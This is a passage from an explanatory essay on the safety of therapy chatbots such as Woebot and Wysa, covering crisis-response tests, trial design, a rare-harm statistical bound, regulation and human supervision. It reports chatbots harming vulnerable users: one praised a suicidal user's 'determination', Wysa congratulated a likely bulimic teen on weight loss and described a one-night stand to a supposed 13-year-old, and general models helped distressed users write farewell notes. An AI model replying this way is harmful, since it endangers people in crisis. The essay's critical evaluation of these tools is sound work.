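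Woebot was scripted, so somebody had presumably written these replies for other situations. The program may have classified the first message as an ordinary relationship problem. The advice to rewrite the thought also shows a limit of automated CBT. Challenging a belief helps when the belief is distorted, but this child's fear would have been accurate, and the child would have needed an adult to step in.

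The apps also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use. The Children's Commissioner for England said the chatbots were not "fit for purpose" for children and young people. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were at least 18. Touchkin, which made Wysa, also promised an update, but defended promoting the app to teenagers. The company said it could ensure that Wysa did not increase the risk of self-harm even when the app misclassified what users wrote. The North East London NHS Foundation Trust, which was recommending Wysa for children's mental health and had already tested it with staff and young people, agreed to test it further.

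Touchkin's defence leaves out the harm of a missed disclosure. A child who tells an app about abuse and gets a breathing exercise may not tell anyone else. Vilaza and McCashin (2021), in *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?*, likewise warn that a bad experience with a chatbot can make people less willing to seek help in person.

The reported exchanges cover only a few messages, too few to give an error rate, and both companies said they would change the software. But they show that approving every reply in advance doesn't make a scripted chatbot safe, because the program can still choose the wrong reply.

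### How chatbots respond to suicidal messages

There is little evidence on how often scripted therapy chatbots miss a suicidal message. *Self-guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Apps for Depression*, a 2021 assessment of 98 apps, found that only 34 listed crisis resources or asked about suicide risk. Six of the apps were conversational agents that offered helplines when users expressed suicidal thoughts. These six were probably scripted, since the assessment predates the spread of generative chatbots. The presence of this feature doesn't show how reliably it works.

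*Evaluation of the Current State of Chatbots for Digital Health* (2023) describes a test of 36 health chatbots with explicit phrases about suicide and depression. Only 16 (44%) responded appropriately, and 14 of those directed the user to a helpline or other emergency service. Half of the chatbots offered therapy or counselling, and others were for purposes such as education or diagnosis, so 44% is not an estimate for therapy chatbots alone.

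Most newer tests concern generative chatbots. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 24 mental health chatbots and five general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent each increasingly serious messages based on the Columbia scale, ending with one about an imminent suicide attempt. No chatbot's responses were adequate, 15 chatbots' responses were marginal and 14 (48%) chatbots' responses were inadequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!"

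Many of the failures involved phone numbers. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most gave American numbers, and only just over half of the apps found the right number even after learning where the user was. A tester in the United States would probably have seen fewer of these errors, and developers could fix them fairly easily. Praising a suicidal person's determination is more worrying because the chatbot misunderstood the message.

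Elbarbary and colleagues' review of 11 studies includes the Polish test but excludes purely rule-based chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the versions of Woebot, Wysa, Youper and Fido used in the main trials.

Setting the threshold for referral is also a problem. *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* reports a 2023 test of 25 counselling agents built on ChatGPT. In one simulation, the agents first recommended human help after the fourth message on average, which the researchers equated with a PHQ-9 score of 12. The agents typically insisted on it only after the ninth and last message, equated with the maximum score of 27. The conversion is crude (three points per message), but most clinicians would want to step in well before the maximum.

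General-purpose models have since improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. The newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user was clearly distressed. Some helped but also told the user to seek support, so a test that only checks for a helpline number would have passed them.

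Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers another evaluation, in which trained psychologists held longer conversations with the models. AI developers pay the evaluator, Mpathic, for advice on improving their models, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Wysa's crisis responses in 2026

Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media researchers tested Wysa and Youper by posing as users aged 8 to 15, and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reviewed the transcripts. They rated Wysa's overall risk to teenagers "unacceptable".

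When a tester expressed suicidal intent, Wysa offered a set of options, including "You misunderstood." Choosing it let the conversation move to a new topic without further assessment, whereas a clinician would ask at least one more question. The option is useful because Wysa does misunderstand people, but a frightened teenager may also choose it to end an awkward conversation. On another occasion, Wysa couldn't find a safety plan the tester had made earlier the same day.

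Wysa also failed to connect signs that appeared in separate messages. One tester mentioned vomiting, extreme exercise and marks on their knuckles, which together suggest bulimia. Wysa offered breathing exercises and later congratulated the tester on losing weight. It started its crisis procedure only when a tester named a laxative. Software that looks for particular phrases can easily miss signs spread across messages, because no single message needs to contain an alarming phrase.

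The assessment describes mental health apps of this kind as using generative AI, and some of Wysa's replies are hard to explain unless it does too. It wrote a poem about its connection with a young user and, in a game with a supposed 13-year-old, said it had had a one-night stand. The version in the NHS trial did not generate its replies. If the current app does, the earlier trials are weaker evidence about its benefits and safety.

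These tests show that dangerous replies can happen but not how often. The researchers had more than 3,100 exchanges across five apps, but they used a single account for Wysa and published no error rates. They also didn't test Wysa's separate service for young people, which institutions provide with human oversight.

Common Sense Media also lists Youper among the apps with unacceptable risks, but the full assessment gives no separate results for it. Youper disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in late April 2026, shortly after the researchers sent the companies their preliminary findings. Its users got no notice or referral, whereas Woebot's had more than two months' warning. A therapist who left patients without notice or a referral could face a malpractice suit. Apple's store appears to have listed Youper again since.

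### How the trials handled harm

The NHS trial of Wysa excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and Woebot Health's trial of a generative chatbot excluded those at highest risk. These exclusions protected participants, but public app stores don't apply them, and the results don't show how the apps perform with the people who most need protection.

The published criteria for the 2017 Woebot trial did not exclude people with suicidal thoughts. The Fido trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot on Anxiety*, set no upper limit on symptom severity. It also excluded anyone having psychotherapy, so its participants had no therapist who might notice them getting worse.

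Trials of medical treatments normally record adverse events, meaning any harmful change in a participant's health, whatever the cause. The 2017 Woebot paper gives no count of them, and the Fido trial's planned outcomes did not include them. Without a count, readers can't tell whether no harm occurred or no one checked for it. The later trial of a generative version of Woebot and the Kai trial both reported adverse events, so recording them is feasible in chatbot research.

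Several studies also left the suicide question, the one most relevant to safety, out of their depression questionnaires. Youper removed it, and three of Woebot's later trials used the PHQ-8, which doesn't include it. Researchers often leave it out because somebody would have to respond to a worrying answer. The 2017 Woebot trial kept the question, and the Woebot group's average answer improved slightly (d = 0.30), but the paper doesn't report whether anyone's answer got worse.

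Lower depression scores don't necessarily mean fewer suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 trials of mental health apps used without other treatment, which found a modest benefit for depression (0.33 standard deviations) but no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

### Why small trials can't detect rare harms

Suppose that none of the 36 people in the Fido group came to serious harm. The true risk could still be well above zero, because a small group can easily be lucky. If each user has a risk p, and one user's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance of seeing no events among 36 people is (1 − p)³⁶. The upper 95% bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

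p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08

Even if none of the 36 users in a trial is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 8%, or one user in 12. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the trial alone can't rule it out. Dividing 3 by the number of users gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, which here is 8.3%.

With 336 users, the number assigned to Kai, the bound falls to about 0.9%. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users with no events. Wysa reports more than 6 million users, so at that rate about 6,000 people would be affected.

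Even this calculation is too optimistic, because some depressed people come to harm whether or not they use a chatbot. If 1% had a serious event without the chatbot and 1.5% with it, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that large is unlikely, so companies would have to monitor safety after release, including what happens to users who stop replying.

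### What the law covers

In the United States, the FDA regulates software according to what its maker intends it to do. If the maker claims that a program treats depression, the program is a medical device and normally needs authorisation. The FDA generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, and its software policy also allows many apps that help people with a diagnosed condition practise coping skills. A maker can therefore usually release a scripted self-help chatbot without FDA review if it avoids claiming that the chatbot treats an illness.

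The apps' regulatory status can confuse users. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe how Woebot's website in 2023 called the app a "non-prescription medical device" while stating that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved it. Wysa has an FDA breakthrough designation for its work on chronic pain and depression, but this designation, like Woebot's, is not an authorisation.

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative devices for mental health. It considered how to test such a device before sale and monitor it afterwards, using the example of a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The committee only advises the agency, so the meeting changed no rules. Scripted CBT software already had a route to authorisation, and in 2024 the FDA cleared one such app, Rejoyn, for prescription use alongside antidepressants.

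States regulate the practice of therapy, and three passed laws in 2025 that bear on therapy chatbots. Illinois prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also prohibits professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so a therapy chatbot would be illegal there even with a supervisor. The law exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

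Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and from offering systems programmed to provide it. It exempts self-help products that don't claim to be professional care. Utah allows generative mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. Its definition of a mental health chatbot excludes programs that provide only scripted output.

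In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health products in 2025. A product counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression, and it does more than present simple information. A scripted chatbot can qualify, but makers of devices in the lowest risk class can register them without an outside body checking the evidence first. Britain also has no general licence for counsellors or psychotherapists, so it has no close equivalent of the Illinois ban.

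| Rules | Scripted self-help | Claim to treat an illness | Therapy without a licensed professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Usually no review if low-risk | Covered as a medical device | Left to the states |
| Illinois | Exempt if it doesn't claim to be therapy | Covered if it amounts to offering therapy | Prohibited |
| Nevada | Exempt if it doesn't claim to be professional care | Covered if presented as professional care | Prohibited for AI systems |
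| Utah | Exempt if output is only scripted | Covered if the chatbot is generative | Allowed with conditions |
| MHRA | Depends on purpose and function | Covered as a medical device | Not covered as such |

Youper used to call itself a "CBT Therapy Chatbot", which would be risky in Illinois or Nevada today. Its current label, "Emotional Health Assistant", is easier to defend, though the exercises could be identical under either name. Claims to treat illness or provide therapy do have legal consequences, so Common Sense Media overstates the problem when it calls the regulation of these apps "essentially nonexistent". The larger gap is in self-help, where a company can avoid most of these rules by choosing its words carefully, even if very ill people use the product.

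### Should a human have to supervise?

The case for supervision is strongest in an emergency. Common Sense Media also tested two services for schools, Alongside and Sonar. Alongside uses a chatbot, while Sonar has trained coaches who send every message with help from AI. When testers simulated crises, a person contacted the test account's guardian and the school within 15 minutes. Neither the consumer version of Wysa nor a helpline number can alert a guardian or school in this way.

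Supporters also point out that users don't stay in the group a product was designed for. Joe Braidwood closed his therapy chatbot, Yara, in 2025, even though he said nothing alarming had happened on it. He told Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, that no clear line separates everyday stress from serious illness, and that anyone can become more fragile at any time. The company was also short of money, so safety was probably not his only reason.

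Vilaza and McCashin favour combining human and automated care. Some of the better trial results come from such combinations, with clinicians monitoring Therabot and reviewing flagged conversations with Kai.

The main argument against requiring human review is cost. Suppose users send 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them reveal serious danger. A good classifier might catch 90 of these and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Staff would have 1,089 messages to review, of which only about one in 12 would be an emergency. At five minutes each, that is about 91 hours of work a day, and the classifier would still miss ten dangerous messages. Much of the work would be at night, which is when, according to Sonar, 77% of its young users get in touch.

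Human oversight can also fail. Alongside's software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a busy school counsellor might have ignored it. Sonar's coaches handle an average of about 15 active conversations at a time, and may come to approve the AI's suggestions with little thought. Some people would also disclose less if they knew that a stranger might read their messages or phone their parents. For an adult who can't get a therapist, the alternative to an unsupervised chatbot may be no help at all, and people are already allowed to use self-help books such as *Mind Over Mood* without a clinician's supervision.

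The comparison with a book works quite well for a scripted exercise in which users mostly press buttons, but less well when users can type whatever is troubling them, because some will disclose abuse or a plan to end their lives and expect a response. It therefore seems reasonable to require human follow-up for chatbots that are marketed as treating depression or that are open to teenagers. For adult self-help, regulators could start with less demanding rules, such as requiring a helpline number that works where the user lives, a follow-up question when a user denies being at risk, and published figures on how many dangerous messages the chatbot misses.
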